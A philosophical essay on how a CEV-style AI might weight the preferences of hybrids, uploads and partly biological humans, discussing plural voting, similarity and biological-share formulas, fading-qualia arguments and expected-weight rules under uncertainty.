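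Kagan's scale measures what a mind can do, whether or not it is biological. *What would qualify an artificial intelligence for moral standing?* (Ladak 2023) describes Kagan's example of a civilisation of alien robots that have goals and make complex plans but feel nothing. A scientist captures one to dissect it, and its mother begs him to stop. Kagan thinks the dissection would be horrendous because the robot is an agent. Ladak points out that the mother's pleading makes it hard to tell whether agency is what moves us. If Kagan is right, the upload would have some standing even if it had no experiences. Moret's test of sentience would not guarantee it that standing.

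Such a scale need not stop at the ordinary human level. To take invented numbers, suppose artificial modules do 60% of the engineer's thinking. A scale of humanness based on the share of biological thinking would give him a weight of 0.4, leaving aside how anyone would measure that share. A scale of mental capacity might instead average his scores on three abilities, with a baseline human scoring 1 on each. If he scores 1.1 for setting his own ends, 1.8 for planning and 1.0 for self-awareness, his weight is 1.3.

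The engineer can now take the hybrid's place in the earlier example, where Ana and Ben prefer outcome A and the hybrid prefers B.

| Basis of the engineer's weight | Weight | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of biological thinking | 0.4 | 11.4 | 9.2 | A |
| Range property | 1 | 12 | 14 | B |
| Mental capacity | 1.3 | 12.3 | 16.4 | B |

If the engineer adds another module that improves his planning, his weight falls if it is based on humanness and rises if it is based on capacity. Someone who wants to give him less than a full vote therefore can't rely on Kagan's argument for degrees of standing. Averaging the two weights would give 0.85, but the result would not measure anything in particular.

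Grading by capacity would also give baseline humans unequal weights. If Ana reasons better than Ben, the same scale might give her 1.05 and him 0.95. Kagan avoids some of this inequality by settling, on practical grounds, for separate levels of status. If the levels are wide enough to treat Ana and Ben as equals, the lawyer would probably stay at their level despite her better memory, and only a very large enhancement would lift someone above it.

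### Welfare, say and membership

A fraction can mix up how much a being's welfare matters, how large its say should be, and whether it belongs to humanity. A four-year-old is fully human and her pain matters as much as an adult's, but she can't vote in national elections. A tourist's welfare matters too, although he has no say in the country he is visiting. The opposite confusion is also possible, as when the three-fifths clause of the US Constitution counted enslaved people towards their states' seats in Congress while they had no say themselves.

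In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) distinguish a digital mind with unusually strong interests from one with a higher moral status. The first might gain ten times as much from an hour of computing as a human would. For the second, even a benefit of the same size would matter more than it would for a human. They also suggest that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they run on and however they came into existence. A faithful upload of the teacher would then have the teacher's status if it also had his kind of experience.

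Bostrom and Shulman do not infer that everyone with equal status must have equal political power. A law might limit the political power of copies produced illegally in large numbers, because otherwise people would have a reason to make more of them. They think that if anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. They offer these ideas tentatively. Limiting the copies' power would be a response to how people could abuse copying, and would not show that a copy's suffering matters less or that the copy is less human.

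The weighted sum multiplies everything a being wants by a single number, so a designer can easily reduce more than intended. The engineer prefers B to A by 7 points. Suppose 5 of these points concern his own life, because B would let him keep his modules running, and 2 concern how other people should live. Ana and Ben together prefer A by 5 points. If the AI halves everything the engineer wants, his 7 points become 3.5 and it chooses A. If it halves only his wishes about other people, he keeps 6 points and it chooses B. A designer who thinks the engineer's welfare matters fully but wants to limit his say over humanity's future would need the second calculation. That would be hard to carry out because many wishes concern both his own life and other people's, such as a wish to raise his children among other hybrids.

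How human a being is doesn't by itself determine how much weight it should get. Someone with one Belgian parent can be a Belgian citizen, and their vote counts as much as any other citizen's. Similarly, a being could be only partly human and still have a full claim to a say.

### A say in proportion to stakes

Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. For example, the residents of a street would have more say over closing it to traffic than people across town. Equal votes are appropriate when stakes are equal, and they may be a sensible approximation when nobody can measure stakes reliably.

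A person's stake depends on how much the options differ for them. By the utilities in the earlier example, Ana's stake is 4, Ben's is 1 and the engineer's is 7. If each casts that many ballots, B wins by 7 to 5, whereas A would win by 2 to 1 with one ballot each. The weighted sum with everyone at 1 also favors B. The two methods agree on any choice between two options, because the margin in ballots equals the difference between the options' total utilities.

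This proposal doesn't justify giving people less weight because they have artificial parts. The engineer's stake is larger than almost anyone's if the AI is deciding whether hybrids may keep their modules, but it may be quite small if the AI is deciding whether to preserve medieval cathedrals. His share of power would therefore change from one decision to the next, unlike a fixed weight of 0.5.

A designer who likes the proposal should not also weight people's utilities by their stakes, because the utilities already reflect those stakes. Suppose that two people each prefer A by 4 points and a third prefers B by 7. Adding the preferences favours A by 8 to 7. Multiplying each preference by the person's stake, which is the same number, makes B win by 49 to 32. Beings with very intense preferences are also a problem for the proposal, because they could claim very large stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey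 think of stakes in terms of people's interests, so a person would not gain power just by caring intensely about how strangers live. CEV is less restrictive, since an extrapolated volition can include wishes about strangers.

### Mill's plural votes and the Belgian experiment

John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), argued that people with better judgment should have more votes. He thought that almost every adult should have a vote, with exceptions such as people who could not read or do simple arithmetic. But he denied that every vote should count equally, because voters exercise power over one another and should prefer that more of it go to people with knowledge and intelligence. He rejected wealth as a qualification for extra votes and suggested using occupation and education, with an examination open to anyone, however poor. In a pamphlet two years earlier,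 he had proposed one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, and five or six for a lawyer or doctor. He also held that the people with extra votes must not be able to outvote everyone else.

Mill's argument is a poor basis for giving the lawyer with the perfect memory a larger vote in CEV, because extrapolation is supposed to give everyone the knowledge and time for reflection that Mill found lacking in labourers. The argument would apply only if some minds remained worse judges even after extrapolation, and it would then support more votes for better judges, whether or not they were human.

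Belgium tried plural voting nationally. In 1893, during a general strike for universal suffrage, its parliament agreed to give every man aged 25 or over at least one vote. A married man or a widower with children received another if he was at least 35 and paid a small household tax. Men with modest property or savings also received one extra vote, and men with a higher diploma or certain public positions received two extra. Women could not vote, and no man could have more than three votes in total.

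At the first election under these rules, in 1894, about 854,000 men had one vote, 294,000 had two and 223,000 had three. The men with extra votes made up 38% of the electorate but held about 60% of the votes, so they could outvote everyone else, which Mill had wanted to prevent. Many of them qualified through property or family rather than education. Belgium called these extra votes, but the results would have been the same if every man's votes had been divided by three, giving a labourer a third of a vote and a professor a full one.

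The compromise did give the vote to about ten times as many men, so unequal votes can help opposing camps reach agreement. But the dispute continued, and the Belgian Workers' Party led further general strikes for equal votes in 1902 and 1913. After the First World War, the king and the main parties accepted that they could not ask men who had been through the war together to go back to unequal votes. They also feared unrest. In the 1919 election, each man over 21 had one vote, and the Catholic Party lost the absolute majority it had held since 1884. The labourers could strike because the country depended on their work. Hybrids with half a vote might have similar power, but a single upload on someone else's computer probably would not.

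## Weight by similarity to humans or by share of biological thinking

Kagan's hierarchy and Mill's plural votes both give more weight to people with more ability, and an enhanced being usually has a lot of it. A designer who wants the engineer with artificial modules to count for less than a baseline human needs a scale of humanness instead. The scale could measure how closely the engineer's mind resembles a human one, or how much of his thinking happens in living tissue. These measures can give opposite results. The retired teacher's upload may think exactly as the teacher did, although it has no living tissue.

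### A formula for similarity

Suppose a designer can describe any mind by its scores for traits such as memory, patience and attachment to family. The designer picks a reference human and works out the distance d between that human and the being in question. One rule for turning the distance into a weight is

w = exp(−d²/2s²)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The tolerance s controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The formula traces one half of the bell curve from statistics, with its peak set at 1.

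| Distance from the reference human | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5s | 0.88 |
| s | 0.61 |
| 2s | 0.14 |
| 3s | 0.01 |

The curve has no sudden drops, so two beings who are almost alike always get almost the same weight. Small differences from the reference lower a being's weight very little. Every weight is above zero and at most 1, so the merged sisters could never get 1.5 under this rule.

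To calculate d, the designer squares the difference on each trait, adds the squares and takes the square root. A natural unit for each trait is its standard deviation, which measures how widely baseline humans spread around their average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lawyer's memory is 5 units above the reference and that she otherwise matches it. Her weight is 0.61 with a tolerance of 5, 0.88 with a tolerance of 10 and 0.14 with a tolerance of 2.5. No fact about her brain is a reason to choose one of these tolerances over the others.

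The list of traits matters just as much. If the designer lists memory for names, faces and documents separately, and she is 5 units above the reference on each, her distance rises to about 8.7. At a tolerance of 5, her weight then falls from 0.61 to 0.22, even though her device hasn't changed. A faithful upload keeps a weight close to 1 if the list contains only mental traits, but its weight falls to 0.14 if the designer adds the single entry "has living cells" and treats their absence as a difference of 10 units.

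The weights also depend on the scale used to set the tolerance. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* describes a space of possible minds in which all humans who have ever lived form "a single tiny dot". A tolerance based on the size of that space would give the lawyer, and probably the engineer, a weight very close to 1, because both are near the dot. The lawyer would fall well outside the human range if the tolerance were based on the differences between humans instead.

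A being's wishes seem to be the most relevant traits for CEV, but if the designer includes them, a being loses weight for wanting something unusual, and the AI gives most influence to those who already agree with the reference human. If the designer leaves wishes out, the rule penalises traits such as a good memory, which may have no effect on what the being wants. The AI may extrapolate unfamiliar minds less accurately, which a defender could cite in support of weighting by similarity, but Yudkowsky's rule about spread already allows for this, one question at a time.

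### The choice of reference human

In a 2010 online discussion of CEV, one participant considered defining a human as any mind within a certain distance of a prototype, but objected that designers who could pick the prototype could make humanity's volition come out however they wished. Giving minds weights that decline smoothly with distance from the prototype has the same weakness.

In an example with invented numbers, hybrids are compared with a reference human on a single trait, attachment to tradition, with a tolerance of 2. Ten hybrids score −2 and want outcome A, and ten others score 2 and want outcome B. If the reference human scores −1, the hybrids who want A get 0.88 of a vote each and those who want B get 0.32, so A wins by 8.8 votes to 3.2. If the reference human scores 1, B wins by the same margin, although either score could belong to an ordinary person.

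Instead of choosing, the designer could use the average of all existing minds. But anyone who can add minds can move that average, as the same participant pointed out. Suppose there are 100 baseline humans who average 0, and somebody creates 50 uploads who all score 6. If the uploads count towards the average, it moves from 0 to 2. With a tolerance of 3, each upload's weight rises from 0.14 to 0.41, while the weight of a baseline human who scores 0 drops from 1 to 0.80. If the uploads don't count, someone must have decided beforehand that they aren't human, which the designer wanted the formula to determine.

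Taking the average on a fixed date, such as the first day of 2000, would stop people from moving it afterwards. Another participant asked why that would be fair, since some groups grew faster than others between 1900 and 2000 and an average from 1900 would therefore be different. This objection is weaker because, although every date benefits some groups, nobody can gain from creating minds now if the date is in the past. The same measure of similarity could be used to discount minds that resemble one another, but that would be a rule against copying and would not measure how human anyone is.

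### What happens to unusual baseline humans

A weight based on distance from the average falls as much for being below average as for being above it. If the lawyer loses 0.39 of a vote for a memory five units above average, a man with severe amnesia loses the same amount for one five units below. A newborn is probably farther from the average adult than either of them and would have almost no weight, although Yudkowsky includes very young children in the extrapolation base.

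The rule would also give ordinary adults reduced and unequal weights, even if there were no hybrids. Suppose the list contains 100 traits that vary independently. Hardly anyone is average on all of them. A typical person is about 10 units from the average, because the squared differences add up to about 100. With a tolerance of 10, that person's weight is 0.61, and about 19 out of 20 people fall between 0.52 and 0.69.

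Fixing every baseline human at 1 and using the formula only for partly human beings would protect the newborn and the man with amnesia, but it would penalise the lawyer for her device. A man born with a memory as good as hers would keep a full vote while she got 0.61, even though they are equally far from the reference.

The problem is clearer in the case of a stroke patient whose memory is 6 units below average. She is a baseline human, so she has a weight of 1. Surgeons then give her an implant that brings her memory to within 2 units of the average. She now resembles the reference human much more than she did before, but she is no longer a baseline human, so the formula applies to her and, at a tolerance of 5, reduces her weight to 0.92.

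A better measure would be the distance to the nearest baseline human instead of the average one. Every baseline human is at distance 0 from themselves, so they get a weight of 1 without a special exception. The patient would be close to people with mild memory loss, and the lawyer might be close to someone with an exceptional natural memory. This is similar to Rawls's circle, except that weight falls gradually outside the circle instead of dropping sharply at its edge.

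This repair also has problems. With 100 traits on the list, even the lawyer's nearest neighbour may be far away. The designer could count the lawyer's earlier self as a neighbour, but the weight would then measure how much the lawyer has changed, and people also change a great deal between the ages of 20 and 70. A single very unusual baseline human would also raise the weight of every hybrid who resembled them, so one new mind might be enough to move this boundary, while it takes many to move an average.

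### Counting neurons and operations

A biological share avoids most of these difficulties because it compares the parts of one being with each other. It needs no reference human, and every baseline human gets a weight of 1, however unusual they are. The designer still has to decide what to measure, and the simplest option is to divide the number of biological neurons by the total number of neurons, biological and artificial.

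The research organisation Rethink Priorities studied neuron counts for a different purpose, to compare welfare across species. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken about 220 million, so weighting by neurons would make a unit of human welfare count about 390 times as much as a unit of chicken welfare. The organisation advises against using the count alone and would treat it as one indicator among several. Bees, for example, have relatively few neurons but can recognise objects across different senses and even play. Most people also don't think that the pain of a child or of someone with a cognitive impairment matters less because they score lower on intelligence tests.

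A thought experiment in Shriver's *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight* poses a particular problem for weighting by biological share. A chain of five neurons replaces one direct connection in a small network, raising its number of neurons from 8 to 13. Each neuron in the chain always triggers the next, so the network still turns the same inputs into the same outputs. Shriver finds it implausible that this 62.5% increase in neurons would increase the network's moral weight by as much. If the five extra neurons were artificial, the biological share would fall from 1 to 8/13, or about 0.62, even though the network would do exactly what it did before.

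Shriver considers the reply that such cases are rare in animals because real brains tend to remove redundant neurons. That doesn't help with hybrids, because the company that builds the engineer's modules can put in as many redundant parts as it likes. It could also build one chip that does the work of a thousand neurons, and the designer would have to decide whether to count one part or a thousand.

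Counting computations instead of neurons would not clearly solve this, because the amount a brain can compute also depends on the connections between its neurons, the distances between them, the speed of their signals and the time they need to recover after firing. According to Rethink Priorities, nobody can yet measure all of these for a whole brain. Counting computations would also give a larger share to whichever part of a person computes less efficiently. Suppose the engineer's brain and his modules each do half of his computing, and a bad software update makes the modules take three times as many steps to reach the same plans. His biological share would fall from 0.5 to 0.25.

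### Measuring what each part contributes

A more promising approach is to ask what difference each part makes. Suppose the engineer scores 1 on a planning test with his brain and modules both working, 0.4 with his brain alone, and 0.3 with the modules alone.

The Shapley value is a standard way to divide a joint result among the parties who produced it. Each party's value is the average of what it contributes when the parties are added one at a time, in every possible order. If the biological part comes first, it contributes 0.4. If it comes second, it raises the score from 0.3 to 1, a contribution of 0.7, so its average is 0.55. The artificial part contributes either 0.3 or 0.6, so its average is 0.45, and the two values sum to 1.

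The biological part's share could also be measured by how far the engineer's score would fall without it. His score would fall from 1 to 0.3, a loss of 0.7. Without the artificial part, he would lose 0.6. These losses add up to 1.3, so they can't be shares of a single whole.

The Shapley value divides the whole between the engineer's two parts and gives the biological part 0.55. Alone, the biological part scores 0.4 and the other part 0.3. The remaining 0.3 appears only when they work together, and no particular share of it comes from either part, just as no particular share of a field's area comes from its length. The Shapley value splits this joint gain equally, which is a fair convention for two business partners but not a fact about how the engineer thinks, so 0.55 isn't simply the biological share.

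The figure also depends on how the designer counts the parts, even when the engineer's thinking stays the same. Suppose the artificial part consists of two modules and neither does anything unless the other is running. If the designer treats the brain and the two modules as three parties, the biological share drops from 0.55 to 0.50. If the designer splits the brain into two halves that need each other and treats the modules as one party, the biological share rises to 0.60.

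In other hybrids the two measures disagree much more widely, as these invented cases show.

| Hybrid | Biology alone | Artificial part alone | Both | Shapley value of biology | Loss if biology stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.7 |
| Neither part works alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Each part is a full backup for the other | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The backup case is the most troubling problem with using the loss as a weight, because a woman who installed a complete backup for her brain and never needed it would drop from a full vote to none.

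These figures all measure performance, whereas CEV works with wishes. A designer could switch off each part in turn and see which wishes remain, but would face the same problem. With only his brain running, the engineer may still want his children to be safe. With only his modules running, no particular wish may remain, and his wish to move the family to another planet may arise only when the two work together.

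### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

The clearest test of weighting by biological share is the case of the woman whose surgeons replace a thousandth of her brain each week with parts that do the same work. Her biological share falls steadily from 1 to 0. Her memory, character and wishes stay as they would have been without the surgery, so the similarity formula doesn't change her weight unless the designer has included living tissue in the list of traits. A supporter of the biological share has to explain what she loses that justifies lowering her weight.

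Her conscious experience might fade, though Chalmers (1995) argues in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* that it would not. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as what it is like to see red. Chalmers defends the principle that any two systems with the same detailed pattern of cause and effect have the same experiences, whether they are made of neurons or silicon.

He begins by supposing the opposite, that a silicon copy of his own brain, called Robot, would feel nothing. Surgeons could then turn him into Robot one neuron at a time, using chips with the same inputs and outputs as the neurons they replace. Along the way, his experience would have to stop suddenly or fade out. If it stopped suddenly, a single neuron could switch all of his experience on or off, and any particular point for this, such as when 50% or 25% of his neurons remained, would be arbitrary.

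If experience faded, there would be a being halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe. Joe watches basketball and praises the bright red and yellow uniforms, but sees only a tepid pink. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only the mildest twinge. He reasons as well as anyone, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences and has no way of finding out. Chalmers thinks it much more plausible that Joe's experience never faded and that Robot is conscious too.

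Chalmers uses another thought experiment to argue that the experiences would also be of the same kind. He imagines a silicon backup for one circuit in his brain, with a switch between the two. If silicon made him see blue where neurons made him see red, someone could flip the switch repeatedly and the apple on his desk would change colour before his eyes. He would notice nothing, because his thinking would be the same as if no one had touched the switch. He says these arguments make their conclusions plausible but don't prove them.

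Chalmers's arguments are stronger than the sorites argument about small replacements, because he accepts there could be a smooth scale from full experience to none. He objects to what the cases in the middle would have to be like.

Chalmers's answer to the philosopher John Searle bears on CEV, although his paper isn't about votes. Searle imagined a patient who goes blind during the replacement and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient could not form the new belief or the desire to cry out, because nothing in the brain's processing has changed. The woman's wishes would stay the same for the same reason, so an AI that extrapolated her volition from how she reasons and chooses would reach the same result in any week of the series. Weighting by biological share would give that volition half as much influence after 500 operations.

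Philosophers disagree about whether Chalmers succeeds. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), thinks the argument fails to persuade the people it is meant for. The woman will sincerely say that nothing has faded, but someone who doubts that silicon can be conscious has no reason to trust a report that comes partly from silicon. Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* rejects Chalmers's own theory of consciousness but finds that the replacement case works just as well without it.

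### Fractions of an experience

Halfway through her operations, the woman might have half as much experience without any change in what it is like. *Quantity of experience* (Bostrom, 2006) shows how a mind could have a fractional amount of experience. Bostrom first argues that two identical brains in the same state have two experiences. Otherwise, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain and do no harm.

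He then imagines a computer with unreliable parts running a program that would produce a conscious mind on an ordinary computer. By luck, every part responds correctly. There is a mind if the parts are almost perfectly reliable, but not if they respond at random and only happen to match the program. Bostrom finds it implausible that the mind would vanish at some exact level of reliability, so he concludes that the quantity of experience varies smoothly with reliability. A system might produce 0.85 of a mind. Red would look just as bright to it, but there would be less experience, in the same sense that one brain produces less than two identical brains.

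This means Joe's experience can fade without his being mistaken about it. He sees bright red, as he says, but there is less of that experience than before. Bostrom points out that this weakens Chalmers's argument but does not show that Chalmers's principle is false.

It is probably the best available account of what half a mind could be, but it doesn't support weighting by biological share. The fraction depends on how reliable the parts are and how independently they work, not on what they are made of. If the woman's artificial parts are as reliable as her neurons, she still has one whole mind after the last operation. If they are more reliable, she may have slightly more than she started with. Tying her fraction to her living tissue would require the further assumption that silicon produces no experience, which is the claim in dispute.

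Bostrom's fractions don't settle how much weight the merged sisters should get either. He describes a computer that engineers gradually divide in two and considers whether it might hold 1.78 minds partway through the division. But both halves of his computer run the same mind, whereas the sisters began with different memories and opinions.

### Why the material might matter

The best answer from people who think biology matters is that nobody could replace the woman's neurons and leave their function unchanged. A neuron passes on electrical signals, but it is also a living cell that feeds and maintains itself in a bath of chemicals. A chip that copied only the signals would leave out the rest, which may be what makes a brain conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth considers the case for a view of this kind in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. Gardels (2026), in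 *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, describes Seth as challenging the idea that complex computation can give rise to consciousness.

Chalmers's reply doesn't help the designer much. His principle covers only systems with the same organisation, so it doesn't apply to silicon if silicon can't reproduce what neurons do. Mogensen's *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* makes the related point that the principle could be true even if the laws of nature allow only neurons and similar cells to have the organisation that consciousness requires. A designer who has to weight real uploads needs to know whether silicon can reproduce what neurons do, and Chalmers's thought experiment assumes that it can.

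The philosopher Ned Block has a different argument, which allows that a chip might do everything a neuron does for the rest of the brain. He distinguishes a role from the mechanism that plays it. A wine glass and a dry biscuit are both fragile because both break when hit, but they break through different mechanisms. Similarly, a neuron and a chip could play the same role, but experience might depend on the mechanism. This view is coherent, but it implies that Joe is either wrong about his own headache or has less of it than he used to.

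The dispute is still open. *AI and Consciousness* lists Seth, Block, Searle and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith among those who think conscious AI is far off, if it is possible at all. It also cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, of whom 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100. A designer who can't decide between the two sides could weight by credence, as Moret proposes, but that wouldn't measure biology.

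Even if consciousness requires a living brain, a biological share may be the wrong measure, because half the living tissue might be enough for all of the consciousness, or for none. Seth mainly doubts that ordinary digital computers could be conscious, and leaves open whether some other artificial systems could be, such as analogue machines or chips built to work like neurons. On his view, a hybrid with the right kind of chip might deserve a full weight with very little living tissue.

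None of this helps the engineer much. Chalmers's argument applies only to beings whose function stays the same, and the engineer's changes. But the worry about him was that his modules might carry the aims of the company that trained them, and measuring his biological share wouldn't reveal that. If the company had grown the same modules from living human neurons and trained them the same way, his biological share would be 1 and the company's aims would still be in his head.

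## Weight by the probability that a being counts as human

Two people can agree on every measurement of the engineer's brain and still disagree about whether he belongs to humanity. A designer who doesn't know which of them is right could weight the engineer's vote by the probability that he counts as human. If the designer thinks there is a 20% chance that hybrids count as human, each hybrid gets a fifth of a vote. A hybrid could also get a fifth of a vote for being 20% human. The difference between these two reasons hardly matters for a single hybrid, but with a large group it can decide who controls the result.

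### Perhaps human and partly human

Suppose technicians find what looks like an upload on an old server. It is either a copy of a real person, whom the designer would count as fully human, or a program that a company trained to imitate people, which the designer would leave out. The designer's credence that it is a copy is 0.2, but it is not 20% human in either case. If someone finds the original scan, the credence rises to 1, and the weight should rise with it.

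The woman whose surgeons replace a thousandth of her brain each week is a different case. A designer who thinks that humanity declines evenly with living tissue would call her 20% human after 800 operations. This designer has the complete surgical record, and no discovery would change the figure.

Both kinds of doubt can apply to one person. If the hospital has lost the record and she is equally likely to have had 200 or 600 operations, she is either 80% or 40% human, and the average is 0.6. Keefe (2017), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, discusses Nicholas Smith's theory that a degree of belief is an expected degree of truth, which would always combine the two kinds of doubt this way. On that theory, the program on the server and the woman after 800 operations both get 0.2.

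### The expected-weight rule

The expected-weight rule sets a being's weight equal to the credence that it belongs in the extrapolation base. The rule follows from the weighted sum if the AI wants the outcome with the highest total for the real members but doesn't know who they are. If p is the credence that a hybrid belongs, its utility u counts in full with probability p and otherwise not at all. Its expected contribution is

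p·u + (1 − p)·0 = p·u

The rule can also be used when a designer is unsure which theory is right. In an earlier example, the engineer had a weight of 0.4 under weighting by biological share and 1 under the range property. A designer with equal credence in both would give him 0.7.

Weighting a being by the probability that it counts as human doesn't minimise the average error in its weight. If a hybrid has a 0.2 probability of counting as human, a weight of 0.2 is wrong by 0.8 a fifth of the time and by 0.2 the rest of the time, so the average error is 0.32. A weight of 0 is wrong by 1 a fifth of the time and right otherwise, so the average error is only 0.2. Someone who wanted only to minimise the average error would leave these hybrids out. The case for 0.2 has to rest on the total utility at stake, or on the view that one large error is worse than several small ones of the same combined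 size.

Philosophers have developed this kind of reasoning mainly for beings that might be sentient. Jeff Sebo's book *The Moral Circle* (2025) is a recent example. In *The Edge of the Moral Circle*, Sebo (2024) says he thinks a being with at least a one in a thousand chance of mattering for its own sake should get some consideration. He would include all vertebrates, many invertebrates and many future AI systems. The expected-weight rule also assumes that a being with a higher chance should get more consideration, but Sebo leaves that open.

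One chapter of Sebo's book is titled "If you might matter, we should assume you do". In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) doubt that Sebo means this literally, and they describe him as neutral between this kind of precautionary view and expected weights. The two views would give hybrids very different votes in CEV. A designer who assumed that every hybrid above Sebo's bar was human would give each one a full vote, whether the credence that it was human was 0.001 or 0.9.

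### Birch's proportionate precautions

Jonathan Birch, in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), also wants people to act before they are certain, but he doesn't turn credence into a weight. He calls a being a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience and is good enough for people to design precautions. His candidates include all adult insects, as well as brain tissue grown from human cells if it has a working brainstem or an artificial equivalent.

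Birch thinks that once a being is a candidate, it is reckless or negligent to put that being at risk of suffering without asking what precautions are proportionate. He would have a panel of citizens decide this by checking whether a proposed measure is permissible in principle, reduces the risk enough without going further than reasonably necessary, and is consistent with how society treats similar cases.

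In CEV, this approach could protect hybrids without giving them votes. A panel might recommend that the AI never alter or switch off a hybrid's modules without consent, and the rule could be just as strict at a credence of 0.2 that the hybrid counts as human as at 0.6. This approach would not satisfy hybrids who also want a say in humanity's future.

Birch defends erring on the side of sentience by arguing that wrongly denying a being's sentience often does more harm than wrongly assuming it. He cites Kate Bainbridge, whose doctors mistakenly believed she was unconscious and kept her intubated for months without sedation. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that caution doesn't settle which mistake to avoid. Someone most cautious about restricting human liberty would demand strong evidence before imposing any precautions.

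Their reply is especially strong for votes. Stunning lobsters before slaughter, one of Birch's proposals, costs farmers money but doesn't reduce their political influence, whereas every vote given to a hybrid dilutes the votes of baseline humans. If the designer wrongly gives hybrids full votes and there are many of them, baseline humans could lose control of their own future.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong expect Birch's panels to protect established human interests, and a panel of baseline humans would probably do the same when judging hybrids. Birch looks for reforms that people with any reasonable view can accept as fair. Sebo reports a related objection from John Adenitire that this could give a veto to anyone with a reasonable view that favours the status quo.

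### One hundred humans and three hundred hybrids

Suppose there are 100 baseline humans and 300 hybrids, and the probability that hybrids count as human is 0.2. The doubt is about hybrids in general, so either all of them count or none do.

Under the expected-weight rule, the hybrids have 300 × 0.2 = 60 votes out of 160, or 37.5%. The designer could instead work out their share in each possibility and then average the shares. If hybrids count, they are 300 of 400 members and hold 75% of the votes. If they don't, they hold none. The average is

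0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 0% = 15%

The results differ because adding up votes gives extra influence to the possibility with more voters. If hybrids count, there are 400 voters, which at a credence of 0.2 gives 80 expected votes. If they don't, there are 100 voters, which at a credence of 0.8 also gives 80. The designer thinks it four times as likely that hybrids don't count, yet the two possibilities get equal influence, so the hybrids get half of the 75% share they would have if they certainly counted. Averaging the shares keeps each possibility's influence in proportion to its credence.

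In the weighted sum, this is a choice between totals and averages. Let a be an outcome's average utility for baseline humans and b its average utility for hybrids. The expected total is 100a + 60b. If the AI instead averages utility over all members in each possibility and then takes the expected value, it gets 0.85a + 0.15b. To outweigh opposing baseline humans, hybrids must on average care about 1.7 times as strongly under the first formula and about 5.7 times under the second.

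The designer could also draw the electorate by lot, including either all the hybrids or none, with a 20% chance of including them. If each group votes as a bloc, the hybrids win by 300 to 100 whenever they are included, so they control the result 20% of the time. Under a weighted majority vote, they lose by 60 to 100 every time.

All this changes if each hybrid's membership is a separate question. For example, 300 old servers might each have an independent 20% chance of holding a real upload. The expected number of humans would then be 60, with about a 95% chance that the actual number is between 46 and 74.

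| Method | All count or none do | Each is a separate question |
|---|---|---|
| Expected weights, share of votes | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Average of the shares | 15% | 37.4% |
| Electorate by lot, chance of control | 20% | almost 0% |
| Weighted majority, chance of control | 0% | 0% |

If the designer were sure that each hybrid was exactly 20% human, there would be no possibilities to average or draw lots over, and the hybrids would have 60 votes out of 160. So 300 beings who are each 20% human can reasonably get 37.5% of the votes, while 300 beings with a 20% chance of all being human might get only 15%.

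Expected weights protect the individual hybrid, whose weight doesn't shrink when there are more hybrids. Averaging the shares protects baseline humans from being outnumbered, because hybrids at a credence of 0.2 can never hold more than 20% of the votes. A lottery gives every possible electorate a chance equal to its credence, but it lets one random draw decide humanity's future. A weighted majority avoids that gamble by giving the decision to the larger bloc of weighted votes. But at a credence of 0.34, the hybrids would have 102 votes and win every time, even though the designer would still think they probably didn't belong in the electorate.

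If either all hybrids count as human or none do, averaging the shares seems better than using expected weights, because a theory about who is human shouldn't gain influence just by including more beings. But averaging makes each hybrid's influence depend on how many other hybrids there are, which a hybrid could fairly resent.

### Swamping by very small credences

Under the expected-weight rule, a trillion beings with a credence of 0.000001 each would together hold a million votes. They might be simple programs that each contain a scrap of data from someone's brain scan. A million votes would overwhelm the 100 baseline humans in the example but would make little difference among eight billion people. Matching today's humanity would take 8,000 trillion such programs, which might be possible if someone copied them deliberately.

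The numbers are already this large for animals. In *Moral Circle Explosion*, Sebo (2022) argues for giving at least some moral consideration to quintillions of beings. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a panel that gives each species seats in proportion to the product of its population, its likelihood of sentience and its degree of sentience. If insects have a 10% chance of being one-millionth as sentient as humans, they would get about a hundred seats for every human one. Sebo calls a similar problem with microbes "Pascal's bugging", after Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweighs everything else.

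Sebo mostly answers with practical reasons for continuing to put humans first, such as the need for someone to look after other species. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that these reasons depend on circumstances and could stop applying. These reasons probably wouldn't apply in CEV, where a very powerful AI could look after other species instead.

A cap would limit a doubtful group's total share, for example to a tenth of all votes. The 300 hybrids would then have about 11 votes in total, or 0.037 each. If their number doubled, each would have half as much. If they turned out to be human, three quarters of humanity would have had a tenth of the votes. The designer would also have to define the groups, because five large kinds of hybrid, each with its own cap, could together hold half the votes.

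The designer could instead ignore all credences below some cut-off, such as one in a thousand. This would exclude the trillion programs, but a trillion beings exactly at the cut-off would still hold a billion votes. The exclusion is most harmful when the programs' chances of being human are independent. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, about a million of them are almost certainly human, and the cut-off would exclude them all.

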